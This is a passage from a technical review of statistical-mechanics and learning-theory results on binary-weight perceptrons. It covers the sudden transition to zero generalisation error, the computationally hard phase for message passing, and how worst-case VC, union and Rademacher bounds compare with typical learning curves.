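For every overlap below 1, the load at which students disappear is at most 1.448, so above that load even the mean number of wrong students goes to zero. The last wrong students to disappear have an error of about 25%. Students with half a percent of their weights wrong have disappeared by a load of 0.68, because there are few of them and their errors are large for so few wrong weights. Close to the teacher, the error is proportional to the square root of the fraction of wrong weights, as it was for pairs of neighbouring solutions in the storage problem.

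This does not happen with continuous weights because ln sin(πε), which is 1/N times the logarithm of the available share of the volume, falls without limit as the weights approach the teacher. At an overlap of 0.999 it is −3.11. For binary weights the same quantity cannot fall below −ln 2 ≈ −0.693, because a single vector is a fraction 2^(−N) of all the possible vectors.

Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved rigorously that the teacher becomes the only solution. For ±1 inputs, they showed that at a load of 2.0821 another solution exists with a probability of only about 2^(−√N), and their numerical results suggested that a load of 1.5 would be enough. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, showed that the mean number of other solutions shrinks as 2^(−c√N), for some constant c, above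 a load of 1.44797 and grows exponentially with N below it. They also reported calculations for up to 1,000,002 weights.

The square root of N in these results comes from students with a single wrong weight. For Gaussian inputs, such a student has an error of about 2/(π√N), so the mean number of them that fit every pattern is about N e^(−2α√N/π). This number shrinks more slowly than the mean number of students that fit every pattern with a fixed fraction of wrong weights, which falls exponentially in N.

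For a unit with 100 weights and 150 Gaussian patterns, adding up the same mean count over all overlaps gives about 0.3 wrong students, so the teacher is the only solution for at least two thirds of such training sets. Finite size also makes a final jump to zero error unavoidable, because a binary student with 1,000 weights cannot have an error between 0 and 2%. *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* finds that a student learning from one example at a time reaches exactly zero error after finitely many steps if N is finite and the weights are discrete. With continuous weights, the error always stays above zero.

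### The typical threshold

Györgyi (1990) and Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990, *Learning from examples in large neural networks*) used methods from statistical physics to predict the sudden drop before anyone had proved it. For a typical training set, the drop happens at a load of 1.245 instead of 1.448.

The calculation follows the one for continuous weights. The teacher is again statistically the same as a random solution, so the overlap between two students equals the overlap R between student and teacher. Lucibello and Malatesta derive two equations for R and a second variable R̂:

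R = ∫ Dz tanh(√R̂ z + R̂),

R̂ = α/(π√(1−R²)) ∫ Dz / H(√(R/(1+R)) z).

Here R̂ measures how strongly the patterns push each weight towards the teacher's value. The push differs from weight to weight, with mean R̂ and variance R̂, and the hyperbolic tangent converts it into the average of that weight over all solutions. The entropy of solutions is

φ = ∫ Dz ln[2 cosh(√R̂ z + R̂)] − ½ R̂(1+R) + 2α ∫ Dx H(u) ln H(u), with u = √(R/(1−R)) x.

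These equations always have the solution R = 1, with R̂ infinite and zero entropy, which represents the teacher alone. At low loads they also have a solution with R below 1 and positive entropy, which represents exponentially many wrong students. As the load increases, the entropy of this second solution falls from ln 2 and reaches zero at a load of 1.245. The overlap is then 0.694, so the wrong students still have 15% of their weights wrong and an error of 25.6%. Binary solutions run out in the same way in the storage problem, where they still differ from each other in 22% of their weights at capacity.

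Physicists call this sudden drop a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. Two separate states exist on both sides of the threshold, but a different one dominates on each side.

The entropy that each pattern removes is the information in its label, because the teacher is equally likely to be any of the solutions. The first labels carry one bit each. Just before the jump, a label carries only 0.57 bits because the solutions already agree on many new inputs. Identifying N binary weights takes N bits, which 1.245N labels supply at an average of 0.80 bits each. The threshold would be 1 only if labels stayed completely unpredictable until the end.

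Between loads of 1.245 and 1.448, all the wrong students counted in the mean come from rare training sets. With 1,000 weights at a load of 1.3, the mean number is about 10^20, but a typical training set has none. No proof that relies on the mean number alone can therefore improve on Lyuu and Rivin's result. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, called the annealed theory a very good approximation when the student can reproduce the teacher's rule exactly. It predicts the right kind of transition, but its threshold is 16% too high.

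### What the theorem on generalised linear models settles

Barbier and colleagues' theorem for models with a weighted sum of random inputs also covers binary weights. It establishes the entropy formula, and the overlap that follows from it, at almost every load. The error therefore drops to zero at the load where the overlap that maximises this formula jumps from below 1 to exactly 1.

The theorem does not give a rigorous decimal value for the threshold. Barbier and colleagues got 1.249 by integrating the formula numerically, without the guaranteed error bounds that Shmalo gave for the storage capacity. Lucibello and Malatesta give 1.245, and the lower figure is right, because the entropy at 1.249 is already slightly negative.

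Even if the overlap converges to 1, a vanishing fraction of the weights could still be wrong. But at any positive load, the mean number of solutions that differ from the teacher in between 1 and εN weights goes to zero for some small fixed ε > 0, because the single-flip term dominates the sum and vanishes. So if a random solution almost certainly lies within εN flips of the teacher, it is almost certainly the teacher.

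### Where the teacher is unique but hard to find

Above a load of 1.245, checking all 2^N binary weight vectors would identify the teacher. Approximate message passing, which achieves the best possible error with continuous Gaussian weights, does not find the teacher until the load reaches about 1.49.

The two equations for R and R̂ explain the delay because they also describe the algorithm's progress. Each round uses the current R to calculate R̂, then uses R̂ to calculate the next R. The algorithm starts with no information about the teacher, so R begins at 0 and rises to the first value that satisfies both equations. At a load of 1.4, it stops at R = 0.79. This solution has negative entropy and represents no actual students, but the algorithm cannot get past it. Physicists call such a state metastable; water that stays liquid below its freezing point is another example.

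The obstacle disappears at the spinodal, the load where the first and second derivatives of the entropy with respect to R are both zero. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) use this condition in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*. Solving it gives a load of 1.492 and an overlap of about 0.9. At higher loads the algorithm continues to R = 1, where all its estimated averages are +1 or −1 and match the teacher's weights.

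Message passing produces an average for each weight, which one can use directly to label new inputs or round to a sign to get a binary unit. Solving the equations gives these errors:

| Load | Random solution | Message passing, rounded to signs | Message passing, averages | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 31% | 26% | 23% | 23% |
| just below 1.245 | 26% | 21% | 19% | 19% |
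| 1.4 | 0 | 17% | 15% | 0 |
| 1.49 | 0 | 13% | 11% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below 1.245, message passing achieves the lowest possible error. Between 1.245 and 1.492, its error keeps falling but stays above that minimum. Barbier and colleagues call this range the hard phase. They know of no efficient algorithm that does better there and tend to believe that none exists, but this has not been proved.

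Benedetti and colleagues report that spectral methods stop at the spinodal too, and that simulations suggest the same for a version of simulated annealing with several coupled copies of the student. They also mention that this kind of barrier is misleading in planted k-XOR-SAT, where every condition fixes the parity of k variables. The metastable state there persists far beyond any fixed load, yet Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly. That method needs equations that are linear modulo 2, which a perceptron does not have.

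Below a load of 1.245, a student can fit the data without finding the teacher, because other solutions exist. Finding any solution nevertheless becomes difficult before the load reaches that point. Baldassi and colleagues found that four heuristics worked well except at loads between about 1 and 1.5. In their replica calculation, the large connected structure of dense solutions breaks up near 1.1, and Benedetti and colleagues estimate that an overlap gap appears near 1.15. Adding patterns therefore makes training harder at first, then easy again above 1.49.

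Training a probability distribution over binary weights, instead of the weights themselves, removes the metastable state. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) uses this method. The distribution has continuous parameters, and its error falls continuously to zero at a load of about 1.7, where stochastic gradient descent reaches perfect generalisation. This is convenient for gradient methods, but message passing needs fewer patterns to generalise perfectly.

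### Training with errors allowed

A simpler version of the transition appears when the student may misclassify some patterns. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, describes a student that chooses each weight vector with a probability proportional to e^(−βE), the factor with which Krauth and Mézard penalised E errors. If the penalty β is very small and the load correspondingly large, only their product matters. The exponent for students with overlap R becomes

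H₂(R) − αβ arccos(R)/π.

The teacher again contributes zero. The largest value for wrong students falls below zero at αβ = 1.69, where the error drops to zero, but a metastable state of poor students persists up to αβ = 2.0821. This number is also the load in Baum and Lyuu's proof. They probably replaced ln(1−ε) with the larger and simpler −ε, then required the resulting bound to have no second maximum.

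Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991), in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, checked this kind of calculation with Monte Carlo simulations and found the predictions quantitatively accurate when β was small and qualitatively right when it was large. Meir and Fontanari (1992), in *Learning from examples in weight-constrained neural networks*, tested replica results for discrete weights with simulations and found three kinds of learning behaviour, depending on the network and the source of its examples.

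Seung and colleagues also studied a unit that outputs the weighted sum without taking its sign. Its error can still drop suddenly when β is large, but only to a small nonzero value, after which it decays exponentially. The natural measure of error for this unit is the squared difference from the teacher's output, which is proportional to the number of wrong weights, whereas the threshold unit's error is proportional to the square root of that number. Very close to the teacher, the number of available weight vectors therefore grows with the number of wrong weights fast enough to outweigh the penalty for error, and a few wrong weights remain. The drop to exactly zero thus depends on both the sharp threshold and the binary weights.

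Simulations that accept errors and move through weight space by random steps may have more trouble than message passing, because the metastable students form a glassy state in which the search freezes. An early calculation by Seung and colleagues put the end of this state at a load of 1.63. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking and corrected the value to 1.67. This suggests that such a search needs more data than message passing, but Barbier and colleagues leave open whether it fails up to that load.

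### Label noise

Sporre mainly studied a student that cannot reproduce the teacher exactly because the teacher has inputs that the student does not see. For the student, the missing inputs act as Gaussian noise on the teacher's weighted sum. If γ² is the share of the teacher's inputs that the student sees, the noise flips a fraction arccos(γ)/π of the labels.

Even a little noise changes the state after the jump. The error of a student relative to the noisy labels is arccos(γR)/π, which no longer has a square-root dependence near R = 1. Small numbers of wrong weights now cost little, as they do for the unit with a linear output, so the best-fitting students are close to the teacher but not identical to it. More noise eventually removes the jump:

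| Labels flipped | Load at which the better state appears | Load of the jump | Load at which the poor state disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| 0.5% | 0.53 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 1.4% | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.69 |
| 2.5% | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.75 |
| 3.1% | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

With more than about 3% of the labels flipped, the two states merge and the error falls smoothly. At large loads, the error approaches the lowest achievable value, and the difference shrinks as (ln α/α)². If the student tolerates many training errors, the jump persists at higher noise levels, up to about 8% flipped labels in the limit of small β. These results come from the replica method and have not been proved. They describe students that minimise training errors, not the best possible predictions from noisy labels.

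### Do solutions from dense regions generalise better?

Below the jump, solutions with many neighbours have a lower error than typical, isolated ones. Baldassi and colleagues trained perceptrons with 10,001 weights on 100 training sets at each load, using the simple rule that gives each weight a hidden odd number. The errors were below the curve for random solutions and closely matched a replica calculation for solutions with as many others as possible differing from them in 2.5% of the weights. In the calculation, such solutions exist up to a load of about 1.2.

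The table of message-passing errors puts a limit on the advantage of solutions from dense regions. Choosing each weight by a majority vote of the solutions gives the highest expected overlap with the teacher, so rounding the averages to signs gives the lowest error that a binary student can achieve from the data. Solutions from dense regions must therefore have an error between 26% and 31% at a load of 1, and between 34% and 41% at a load of 0.5. Their advantage is real but at most about five to seven percentage points, much smaller than the drop at 1.245.

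Solutions with many neighbours plausibly generalise better because they lie closer to the centre of the solution set, and the centre predicts better than a random member. The calculation by Baldassi and colleagues fits this explanation. When they counted neighbours at larger distances, the selected solutions generalised better still. The error stopped falling when the local entropy reached that of the whole solution set.

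The teacher is an isolated solution, and Baldassi and colleagues found that only its zero generalisation error distinguishes it from other typical solutions. Searching for dense regions of solutions therefore leads away from the teacher, but it improves the average prediction.

Two other approaches lead to the same dense regions. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (2023) describes a simpler one, requiring a large margin. Typical solutions with a large enough margin are densely surrounded by other solutions, and those with the largest possible margin have the most neighbours. *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks* (2017) describes training a distribution over binary weights. At a load of 0.55, the most likely weight vector of a sufficiently concentrated distribution typically lies in a dense region.

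Accepting some training errors can help in the range where the teacher is hard to find. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* finds that dense regions of vectors with a few errors persist at loads where dense regions of exact solutions no longer exist. The more errors are allowed, the higher the load at which these regions disappear. A message-passing algorithm aimed at these regions found students that generalised well, even where it could find neither the teacher nor any other exact solution. At a load of 1.4, where the teacher is the only exact solution, rounded message passing gives a binary unit with an error of 17%, which shows that such students can exist.

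### Other output rules

*Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* finds a sudden drop in error and a hard range with three labels as well. Both thresholds are roughly twice as high as with two labels, because the student has to recover two binary numbers per input instead of one.

Changing the output rule can widen the hard range considerably. Barbier and colleagues studied a unit whose output depends only on whether the absolute value of the weighted sum is large or small, with the boundary at 0.6745 so that both labels are equally common. The best possible student does no better than guessing below a load of 1 and makes no errors above it. A load of 1 is the lowest threshold possible with N binary weights, and each label provides a full bit of information until the teacher is known. Message passing does no better than guessing up to a load of 1.36 and finds the teacher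 only above 1.566.

Benedetti and colleagues studied a more extreme case, the square-wave perceptron, whose output switches between +1 and −1 each time the weighted sum crosses a multiple of a width δ. When δ is very small, any student that differs from the teacher in a fixed share of its weights agrees with it on only half of all inputs. The logarithm in s(R) is then −ln 2 at every overlap below 1, so s(R) is at most (1−α) ln 2 and the wrong students disappear at a load of 1. But the load that message passing needs grows without limit as δ shrinks.

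Fast alternation makes the direction of the teacher's weights hard to find. For an ordinary perceptron, the average of all inputs labelled +1 points slightly towards the teacher's weight vector, and Hebb's rule and message passing use this bias as a starting point. The bias vanishes as δ goes to zero.

It also vanishes for a much simpler rule with only three changes of sign, at −γ, 0 and γ, when γ is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.177. Close to this value, message passing needs a load of about 0.68 divided by the distance between γ and √(2 ln 2), so at a distance of 0.1 it needs nearly seven patterns per weight. Simulations with 5,000 weights and 20 training sets per setting followed the predicted threshold. Benedetti and colleagues suggest that such units could be useful in cryptography, since it is easy to compute labels from a secret set of weights but hard to recover the weights from the labels.

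## What do worst-case bounds guarantee for the same units?

A worst-case bound limits a student's error for any input distribution and any teacher. For continuous weights, the best worst-case bounds fall as 1/α, like the typical error, and are two or three times larger. The standard bound for every student that fits the training set has an extra logarithmic factor, and at a load of 100 it is about 29 times the error of a random solution. For binary weights, the guarantee also falls smoothly as 1/α, even though the typical error for Gaussian inputs drops to zero at a load of 1.245.

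### Adding up the chances of a lucky fit

A student with error ε fits P random training patterns with probability (1−ε)^P. With 200 patterns, a student that errs 5% of the time fits them all with probability 0.00004. But this calculation applies to a student chosen before we see the data. If we search for a student that fits, we may find one that fits by chance.

The union bound covers this case by adding up the probabilities for all possible students. With binary weights there are at most 2^N bad ones, so the chance that any student with error above ε fits everything is at most 2^N (1−ε)^P. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every fitting student has an error of at most

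1 − (δ/2^N)^(1/P).

For large N, the choice of δ hardly matters and the bound becomes 1 − 2^(−1/α). At α = 2 the bound is 0.29, although the typical error is already zero. For large α the bound is about 0.69/α.

The argument assumes only that the training and new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. It treats all 2^N weight vectors as if their errors were only just above ε. Lyuu and Rivin instead counted the vectors at each distance from the teacher and obtained zero error above a load of 1.448, but their count requires knowing the input distribution.

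### Counting labellings instead of weight vectors

There are infinitely many continuous weight vectors, so the sum over students has to be replaced by a finite one. Many weight vectors produce the same labels on a given set of inputs, so the sum can run over the different labellings instead. The growth function is the largest number of different labellings that a class of units can produce on P inputs. For continuous perceptrons, it is Cover's count C(P, N).

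The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size D of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in all 2^D ways. Such a set is called shattered. Sauer's lemma states that any class with VC dimension D produces at most

(P choose 0) + (P choose 1) + … + (P choose D)

labellings of P inputs. The number of labellings can therefore double with each new input up to D inputs, but eventually it grows only like a power of P.

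A continuous perceptron with its threshold at zero has VC dimension N. If N inputs are linearly independent, the equations w·ξ_a = y_a have a solution for every choice of labels y_a. Any N+1 inputs satisfy some linear relation Σ c_a ξ_a = 0 with coefficients that are not all zero. Suppose each input is labelled with the sign of its coefficient c_a. A weight vector that fitted these labels would make Σ c_a (w·ξ_a) positive, but this sum is zero, so no weight vector fits them. An adjustable threshold raises the VC dimension to N+1, as Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) note in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*.

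Sauer's lemma also connects the VC dimension to storage capacity. Divided by 2^P, the sum in the lemma is the probability that P coin tosses give at most D heads, which goes to zero once P is a fixed fraction above 2D. So no class can store many more than 2D random patterns. A continuous perceptron reaches this limit, since its VC dimension is N and its capacity is 2N. Between N and 2N patterns, some labellings are impossible, but random labels rarely produce one of them. With 100 weights and 150 patterns, only about 0.002% of the labellings are impossible.

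### The VC dimension with binary weights

A binary perceptron has 2^N weight vectors, so it cannot shatter more than N inputs. If inputs may contain zeros, it can shatter the N unit vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The label of the i-th unit vector is the sign of w_i, so setting w_i = y_i gives any labelling. For real-valued inputs, the VC dimension is therefore N for both binary and continuous weights, although their capacities are 0.833N and 2N respectively.

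Inputs of ±1 are much harder to analyse. The first three inputs in the opening three-weight example are shattered, because each of the eight weight vectors labels them differently. *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the Ising-perceptron* (Mertens, 1996) generalised this example to a shattered set of (N+3)/2 patterns for every odd N. Random searches found sets of this size but no larger ones.

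To find the exact value, Mertens searched the tree of all shattered sets, in which each branch adds one pattern. If the rarest labelling of a set comes from f weight vectors, at most log₂ f more patterns can fit, because each new pattern has to split those f vectors into two non-empty groups. This rule prunes many branches, but the search still took 6.5 hours for nine weights, compared with less than a second for seven. For larger units, Mertens and Engel (1996), in *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights*, examined only selected sets, mostly of nearly orthogonal patterns, so those results are lower bounds:

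| Weights N | Largest shattered set found | (N+3)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (exact) | 3 |
| 5 | 4 (exact) | 4 |
| 7 | 7 (exact) | 5 |
| 9 | 7 (exact) | 6 |
| 15 | 13 | 9 |
| 17 | 13 | 10 |
| 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 27 | 19 | 15 |
| 31 | 24 | 17 |

Random patterns stop being shattered at about N/2 on average, so averages over random inputs cannot determine the VC dimension. Mertens and Engel concluded that if the ratio of VC dimension to N has a limit, it is probably above 0.5. Mertens doubted that a limit exists, because the values jump at N = 7, 15 and 31, each one less than a power of two. The evidence for a limit above 0.5 is thin. The best lower bound Mertens and Engel proved for all large N is (N+9)/2, and its ratio to N tends to only 0.5. They expected a higher limit because the constant in the bound kept rising as they searched larger units.

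### A bound for every student that fits

A second set of P examples makes it possible to apply the union bound to continuous weights. A student that fits the first set but has error above ε will probably misclassify at least εP/2 of the second. If all 2P examples are shuffled and split into two halves, the chance that all k errors of a given labelling land in the second half is at most 2^(−k). The union bound then needs only one term for each labelling of the 2P inputs that a student can produce, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of these labellings.

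The result is a classical bound, which Hanneke (2015) gives in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* with constants due to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. With probability at least 1−δ, every student that fits P examples has an error of at most

(2/P) [D log₂(2eP/D) + log₂(2/δ)].

For a large continuous perceptron, the bound becomes (2/α) log₂(2eα). It exceeds 1 up to a load of about 12 and falls below 1/2, the error rate of guessing, only above a load of 29. At a load of 100 it is 0.18, compared with 0.0062 for Gibbs learning. Replacing Sauer's lemma with Cover's exact count would lower the bound at a load of 10 only from 1.153 to 1.146, so the lemma contributes little to its looseness.

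The logarithm appears because the number of labellings keeps growing with P. Binary weights avoid it, because they never produce more than 2^N labellings.

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire instead bounded the expected error of any fitting student, averaged over training sets. At very large loads their bound is close to (ln α)/α, about a third of the classical one. With a good choice of the free parameter in their proof, the bound is 0.54 at a load of 10 and 0.081 at a load of 100. They also cite a theorem that a bound covering every class and every fitting student cannot have a leading constant below 1−1/e, about 0.63, so any such bound must include a logarithm.

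### Removing the logarithm

A learner designed for the purpose can do better. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1990), in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, constructed one whose expected error is at most D/(P+1), or about 1/α for a perceptron. It is called the one-inclusion graph algorithm, and it works as follows:

1. Take the P training inputs together with the new one, and list every labelling of them that the class can produce.
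2. Connect two labellings if they differ on a single input.
3. Give each connection a direction, so that at most D connections lead away from any labelling. This is always possible for a class with VC dimension D.
4. If the known labels leave two possible labellings, predict the one to which their connection leads. If they leave only one, predict that.

The algorithm makes a mistake only if the connection for the new input leads away from the true labelling. The new input is equally likely to be any of the P+1 inputs, and at most D of them have such a connection.

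With two weights, the labellings correspond to arcs of a circle and the connections form a ring. If all the connections point clockwise, exactly one leads away from each labelling, and the error is 1/(P+1). After nine patterns the error is 10%, compared with 6.7% for a random solution and 5% for the midpoint of the arc.

This bound also limits the error of the two standard students in the typical-case theory, Bayes-optimal voting and Gibbs learning. If the teacher is drawn from a known distribution, Bayes-optimal voting has the lowest average error of any method, so its expected error is at most about 1/α for any input distribution. Gibbs learning errs at most twice as often, so its expected error is at most about 2/α. The factor of two arises because, when the solutions split p to 1−p on a new input, a random solution disagrees with a random teacher with probability 2p(1−p). This is at most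 twice the smaller share, which is the probability that the vote is wrong.

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire report a matching lower bound: for some input distribution and some distribution of teachers, every learner of threshold units has an error of at least about 0.5/α. The typical Bayes-optimal error for Gaussian inputs, 0.442/α, is only 12% lower, so Gaussian inputs are nearly as hard as this specially constructed case. They conjectured that 0.5 was the correct constant for every class. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) disproves this by showing that the original constant of 1 is the best possible for classes in general, though threshold units could still have a smaller one.

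A bound on the expected error does not determine how often a training set gives a much worse result. Hanneke removed the logarithm from the high-probability bound too, by training many students on overlapping subsets of the data and taking a majority vote. The method makes 243 subsets from 1,024 examples. If the vote is wrong on some input, many pairs of students are both wrong on it. The subsets can be arranged so that the second student in a pair has trained on examples the first has not seen. Only about a constant times N of these examples fall in the region where the first student is wrong, so when the classical bound is applied to that region alone, its logarithmic factor is a constant.

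The resulting error is at most

1800 [D + ln(18/δ)]/(P+1).

This bound has the best possible form, because no learner can guarantee an error below about (D−1)/(32P) for all distributions. But its constant is large. For a large perceptron the bound is 1800/α, which stays above the classical bound until the load reaches about 10^270. Hanneke acknowledged that the constants are large and suggested improving them as the next step.

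Perceptrons do not need voting to remove the logarithm from the bound. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved a bound without it for the support vector machine, which is the maximum-margin student, in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*. For some other classes, no learner restricted to the class can avoid the logarithm, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts.

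### Bounds from random labels and from margins

The Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random binary labels, each equally likely, on the actual input distribution. For perceptrons, it is 1 minus twice the smallest fraction of errors any weight vector makes on such labels. With high probability, it limits the gap between training error and true error for every weight vector. Abbara and colleagues pointed out that physicists had long been calculating this smallest number of errors, which they call the ground-state energy.

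Below the storage capacity, which is a load of 2 for continuous weights and 0.833 for binary ones, a unit can fit all random labels, so the complexity is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. At large loads α, the complexity falls as 1/√α. Hebb's rule gives a simple lower limit for it. With random labels, the stabilities of the training patterns have mean 1/√α and variance one, so the complexity is at least 0.25 at a load of 10 and 0.080 at a load of 100. For binary weights, clipping the Hebb rule's weights to their signs shows that the complexity is at least 0.43 at a load of 2, which already makes this bound worse than the union bound.

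The general VC bound also falls as 1/√α. Aubin and colleagues contrasted this with the 1/α rate of the best students, and concluded that the bound falls more slowly because it holds for all weights at once. They cite a replica calculation in which some weight vectors have a gap of order 1/√α. However, at large loads those vectors must misclassify some training patterns, because the classical bound limits the generalisation error of every student that fits them all to (2/α) log₂(2eα). For students that fit, a uniform bound is therefore looser than 1/α by only a constant and a logarithmic factor, rather than by a factor of √α.

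The two rates differ because of chance fluctuations. A student with a true error of 30% typically has a training error that differs from this by about 0.46/√P. Fitting every pattern would require a much larger deviation, and the probability of such a deviation falls exponentially with P.

Margin bounds use the distance between the patterns and the student's plane instead of the number of weights. The one Aubin and colleagues tested is about 4/(κ√α), where κ is the largest margin a student can achieve. At small loads κ is close to 1/√α, so the bound is about 4. At large loads κ shrinks to about 1/α, and the bound grows as 4√α. At a load of 100 the bound is about 40, while the student's actual error is 0.5%. A margin bound can be useful when the inputs stay well away from the teacher's plane, but Gaussian inputs come arbitrarily close to it.

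### Guarantees beside typical errors

For large units with continuous weights, the bounds and the typical errors compare as follows:

| Student | Inputs | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fitting student, with high probability | any | above 1 | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| Any fitting student, on average | any | 0.54 | 0.081 | 0.011 |
| Every fitting student, Rademacher bound | Gaussian | at least 0.25 | at least 0.080 | at least 0.025 |
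| Gibbs learning, guarantee | any | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Bayes-optimal voting, guarantee | any | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Gibbs learning, typical error | Gaussian | 0.062 | 0.0062 | 0.00062 |
| Bayes-optimal voting, typical error | Gaussian | 0.044 | 0.0044 | 0.00044 |

The guarantees for Gibbs learning and Bayes-optimal voting exceed the actual errors by constant factors, 3.2 and 2.3 respectively, at every large load α. The classical bound has an extra logarithmic factor, so its ratio to the Gibbs error rises slowly, from 29 at a load of 100 to 40 at a load of 1,000. The Rademacher bound has the wrong power of α, so its ratio to the Gibbs error more than triples over the same range, from at least 13 to at least 40.

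With binary weights, the worst-case and typical-case learning curves have different shapes, and no better proof can remove the difference while the input distribution remains arbitrary. Suppose the inputs are the N coordinate unit vectors, with one appearing most of the time and the other N−1 equally sharing a total probability of 1/α. After αN examples, about 37% of the rare inputs have not appeared. Each input reveals only one weight, so if the teacher's weights are random, no learner can do better than guess the missing labels. The expected error is then about 0.18/α, or 0.09 at a load of α = 2.

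A fitting student could also get every missing label wrong, giving an error of 0.18 at that load. The union bound of 0.29 is therefore at most 1.6 times the smallest bound that holds for every fitting student and every input distribution.

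## Can one theory give both the guarantee and the true learning curve?

One theory can give both, but only in part. If we know the input distribution and there are finitely many students, we can sort the students by error. This gives an error bound that holds for every student that fits the examples, and the bound can drop suddenly, as the true learning curve does. If we don't know the input distribution, we can still bound the total number of mistakes quite closely, but we can't tell when they will happen.

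### Where the pessimism comes from

In their 1994 paper on Bayesian learning, Haussler and colleagues traced the pessimism of VC bounds to three assumptions: the hardest possible teacher, the hardest possible input distribution and the worst student among all that fit. For continuous weights, the input distribution and the choice of student matter as follows:

| Inputs | Student | Error at α = 10 | Error at α = 100 |
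|---|---|---|---|
| any | any that fits | at most 0.54 | at most 0.081 |
| Gaussian | any that fits | at most 0.146 | at most 0.015 |
| Gaussian | random solution | 0.062 | 0.0062 |
| Gaussian | Bayes-optimal vote | 0.044 | 0.0044 |

At a load of 100, assuming Gaussian inputs lowers the guaranteed bound on the error by a factor of about 5. Considering a random student that fits the examples, instead of the worst such student, lowers the error by at most another factor of 2.4.

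The Gaussian bound for every fitting student follows from the comparison theorem in Stojnic's capacity proof. A student at angle θ to the teacher gets part of each stability from the direction it shares with the teacher, and its perpendicular component has to make up any shortfall. It can fit all the patterns only if

α (θ − sin θ cos θ)/(π sin² θ) ≤ 1.

At 90 degrees the teacher's direction does not help the student fit the examples, and the condition becomes α ≤ 2, where 2 is the storage capacity. At small angles the left side of the condition is about 2αε/3, so no student that fits the examples has an error ε above about 1.5/α.

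All teachers are equivalent for Gaussian inputs, but a learner could still favour one, for instance by always returning the same weights. Maurer and Pontil's *A Uniform Lower Error Bound for Half-Space Learning* excludes such learners by requiring that rotating the training inputs rotates the learned weights in the same way. For inputs uniform on the sphere, it gives a lower bound on the error that holds for every teacher. A learner restricted to ±1 weights does not meet the rotation condition, so it can still reach zero error when the teacher is binary.

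### When the logarithm is real

Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, showed that the logarithm in the classical bound for every fitting student cannot be removed in general. For a perceptron with at least three weights, they chose an input distribution and a teacher together so that, with at least a fixed probability, some fitting student has an error of order (N/P) ln(P/N).

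With two weights, the logarithm disappears for every input distribution. Turning a student further from the teacher, clockwise or anticlockwise, only adds to the inputs it mislabels. In each direction, a student with an error above ε can fit the training data only if no training input fell in a fixed region of probability at least ε. The chance that such a student exists is therefore at most 2(1−ε)^P, and the worst student that fits the data has a mean error of at most 2/(P+1). For nine training inputs, this bound is 20%. With Gaussian inputs, the worst student is at the far end of the remaining arc and has a mean error of 15%, compared with 6.7% for a random solution.

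With more weights, assumptions about the inputs can remove the logarithm. Philip Long proved in 1995 that, for uniform inputs, no learner can guarantee an error below order N/P. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved that every student that fits the examples achieves this rate if the input distribution has mean zero and is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density is concave. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex sets are log-concave, but distributions over ±1 inputs are not.

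Their proof follows the students that remain as patterns arrive. If all of them are within a small angle of the teacher, nearly all their disagreements with it are on inputs in a narrow band around any one student's plane. To halve the largest error, it is enough for the students to get a fixed large share of the inputs in this band right. The classical bound guarantees this after a number of band patterns proportional to N, because its logarithmic factor is constant when the target error is fixed. The band is half as wide at the next stage, so getting the same number of band patterns takes twice as many patterns in total. The number of patterns per stage grows as N, 2N, 4N and so on up to order N/ε, and the sum is at most about twice the last term.

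Balcan and Long also proved a matching lower bound for every log-concave distribution whose inputs span the full space. The best error a learner can guarantee is therefore proportional to 1/α for all of these distributions, although the proof does not give the constants. If the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled and asks only about those in the band, the number of labels it needs grows roughly as N ln(1/ε) instead of N/ε.

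### Sorting students by their error

In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues tightened the union bound for binary weights by using each student's actual error. They grouped students with equal error into "error shells". A shell of Q students with error ε contributes Q(1−ε)^P to the bound.

Suppose that a shell contains at most e^(N s(ε)) students. Its contribution is then at most

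exp{N [s(ε) + α ln(1−ε)]},

which vanishes for large N if s(ε) is smaller than −α ln(1−ε). To find the bound, we plot both curves against ε and read off the largest error at which they meet. As N grows, the probability that every fitting student has an error below this value, or above it by no more than an arbitrarily small amount, tends to one. The theorem requires only that the number of shells grows more slowly than any exponential in N. Binary perceptrons have N+1 shells, one for each possible number of wrong weights.

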